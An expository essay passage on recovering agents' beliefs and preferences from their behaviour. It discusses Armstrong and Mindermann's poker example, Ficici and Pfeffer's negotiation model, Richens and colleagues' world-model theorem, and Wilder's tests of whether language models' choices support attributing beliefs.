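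But if we know that Ana maximises expected utility in the ordinary way, we can rule out the reversed interpretation, although we may still face the ambiguities we found with Dora and Karl. We could also rule it out by assuming, as Baker and colleagues do, that people believe what they see, since the reversed interpretation implies that Ana is confident it is dry when she is standing in a downpour. Neither assumption follows from her behaviour, so Armstrong's conclusion stands. Even so, beliefs may be easier to recover than desires, since we can often see what evidence a person has but have no equally direct evidence of what she wants.

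In Armstrong and Mindermann's own example, two different pairs of belief and desire explain the same action. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only a pair of tens could beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls instead of folding. She may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does have them. Calling is her best choice in both cases, given what she believes and wants, but her belief about who will win in one case is the opposite of her belief in the other.

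We could find out by watching her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. This would help for the same reason that the student's view of the far parking spot did. We could also look at how she decides. If she were running a program that estimated her chances from the cards alone, the first account would be right. But we would have to be sure that the part of the program labelled "chance of winning" really represented her chance of winning.

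### Preferences and beliefs in a negotiation

Negotiators often offer more than the other side would have accepted. They may be generous, or they may wrongly believe that the other side would refuse anything less. *Simultaneously Modeling Humans' Preferences and their Beliefs about Others' Preferences* (Ficici and Pfeffer, 2008) presents a model that can separate these explanations.

One player, the proposer, offers to exchange coloured chips that both players need to reach a goal on a board. The responder can accept, refuse, or take a competing offer that the proposer can't see. In the model, the proposer's utility for an offer is a weighted sum of the two players' gains. She values making the offer at

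EU(offer) = U(offer) × Pr(the responder accepts)

The probability here is her own belief. It rises along an S-shaped curve as the offer becomes more attractive to the responder. The curve's position and steepness depend on what she thinks the responder wants and how good she expects the competing offer to be. She makes offers with higher expected utility more often, according to a fixed formula, so we can infer her expected utilities from how often she makes each offer.

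To see how the proof works, suppose that offers differ only in size, and that larger ones are better for both players. We find that the proposer's expected utilities are 1.15, 3.15 and 20 for offers of size 1, 2 and 10. The responder is almost certain to accept a very large offer, so we can take 20 as the proposer's utility when the offer of size 10 is accepted, which is 2 per unit of size. The two smaller offers therefore have utilities of 2 and 4 if accepted. Dividing 1.15 by 2 and 3.15 by 4, we get believed probabilities of acceptance of about 0.58 and 0.79. Only one curve of the assumed shape passes through both points.

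Ficici and Pfeffer prove that no two settings of a proposer's preferences and beliefs produce the same behaviour over all possible offers. Their proof covers a single type of proposer, and they acknowledge that different mixtures of types in a population might produce the same behaviour.

We couldn't separate Ana's credence from her dislike of rain because they always appeared as a product. The proposer's belief and utility are also multiplied together, but we can separate them if we assume that her utility grows in a straight line, because probability levels off at 1. If her utility also levelled off, we could mistake that for a belief about the responder. Ficici and Pfeffer acknowledge that a proposer might make generous offers because she dislikes the risk of a refusal, a motive their model leaves out.

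Their experiment also shows how far a proof about all possible offers is from a usable result. From 69 participants, they collected 536 proposals. They compared versions of the model by how badly each predicted proposals that they had not used for fitting, so lower scores are better:

| What proposers believe about responders | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| They have the same preferences as the proposer | 4.50 |
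| Nothing (the model leaves out such beliefs) | 4.42 |
| The truth, as estimated from responders' choices | 4.09 |
| Whatever fits best, the same for all proposers | 4.08 |
| Whatever fits best, allowing different beliefs | 4.07 |

We can be fairly confident that proposers did not assume that responders were like themselves, because a model with that assumption did worse than one with no beliefs at all. Ficici and Pfeffer also infer that proposers had slightly incorrect beliefs, but this rests on the difference between 4.09 and 4.07, with a p-value of 0.07. In the best-fitting version, about a quarter of proposers act as though 97 per cent of responders were of one type, when the true figure was about 67 per cent, but a version with correct beliefs predicts almost as well.

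### Recovering a model of the world from success

We can also learn more by giving an agent many different goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that succeeds at enough of them must have a policy that encodes an accurate model of its surroundings. This model gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the agent's action.

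They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent is given a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. The agent need not be perfect, but if its maximum failure rate is δ, its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have.

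Suppose a robot can press a lever that opens a door with probability 0.7, and we want to recover this number from what the robot does. We give it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- press the lever 10 times, with the door opening more than r times;
- press the lever 10 times, with the door opening at most r times.

The robot has to commit to one of these, and its actions show which. If r is 6, the first has a probability of 0.65, so a perfect robot chooses it. If r is 7, the second has a probability of 0.62, so it switches. Only a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would make a perfect robot switch at that point. With 100 presses, it would switch at 70, which narrows the range to between about 0.694 and 0.704. We repeat this for every state, action and next state.

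An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late. If P is the true probability, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the recovered value is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.7, this gives:

| Longest sequence of sub-goals (n) | Maximum failure rate (δ) | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.06 |

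An agent that often fails can still reveal an accurate model if its goals are long enough. But an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action may reveal nothing. Richens and colleagues construct one that behaves perfectly whatever the probabilities are.

They also tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply. But the average error was low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

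The procedure resembles Savage's method but uses counts of successes instead of lottery tickets. The interpreter needs only the agent's policy, not a full ranking of acts, and doesn't have to assume Savage's axioms. She avoids the trade-off between credence and utility because she sets the goal herself. Setting the goal is reasonable for a machine that takes goals as input, though we still have to assume that it adopts them. With a human agent, we would have to know that the person had accepted our goal and cared about nothing else.

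The theorem also assumes that the agent succeeds. The model we recover is close to the truth because a badly mistaken agent would not have met the standard. We therefore can't use the theorem to find serious false beliefs, which were what made the student's walk interesting. The theorem may not apply to an agent that knows its surroundings well but plans badly. Richens and colleagues say they show only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

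They offer a variant that comes closer to attributing beliefs. It assumes that the agent has a model of the world and that its behaviour would be nearly as successful as possible if that model were true, rather than that the agent succeeds in the real world. The same procedure recovers the agent's model, with the same bound on the error, even if the model is wrong. This gives us determinacy and allows for mistakes. But it excludes the reversed interpretation of Ana by stipulation, because it assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it in the ordinary way.

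In 2024, Richens and Tom Everitt proved a related result. An agent that can adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Suppose two gauges on a machine always move together. To achieve goals that involve the gauges, a robot only needs to know how they move. If somebody might disconnect one of them, the robot also needs to know which gauge drives the other. We can therefore learn about some of the robot's beliefs only by watching it in altered surroundings, however many goals we give it in the original ones.

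### Choices made by language models

Researchers have started to ask whether the choices of large language models are orderly enough for us to attribute beliefs to them. In an essay on the psychology of these models, Wilder proposes to attribute beliefs to a system if this lets us infer what it will do in one situation from what it does in others. He agrees that we can explain any behaviour by sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences, and sees no way to avoid relying on a standard for how a rational agent would form beliefs and act on them.

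His student Khurram Yamin has tested models on simple decisions, in which the model doesn't know some fact about the world and picks an action from a short list. One test is whether the belief we attribute captures all the information the model uses. Suppose that in each of 1,000 cases we attribute to the model a credence of 0.7 that the patient is ill. If it recommends treatment more often for the patients who are actually ill, its choices must draw on information that the credence leaves out. According to Wilder, the models, especially the strong ones, come close to meeting such conditions.

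He concludes that it is useful to describe language models as having beliefs, at least for tasks like these, and that researchers need to try harder tasks. He is right to limit his conclusion, because a simple program that calculated a risk score and recommended treatment above a threshold would pass the same test. Passing therefore shows that a belief can summarise the model's choices, but not that the model has a belief in any richer sense.

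Wilder also asks which system would have the beliefs. It might be the underlying model, the model with particular instructions, or the model together with a whole conversation. Suppose the same model recommends treatment when we ask it to play a cautious doctor and advises against it when we ask it to play a bold one. Suppose also that no single set of beliefs and desires fits both answers. We could then count two agents, each of which may be coherent, or one agent that either has inconsistent beliefs or does not usefully count as having any.
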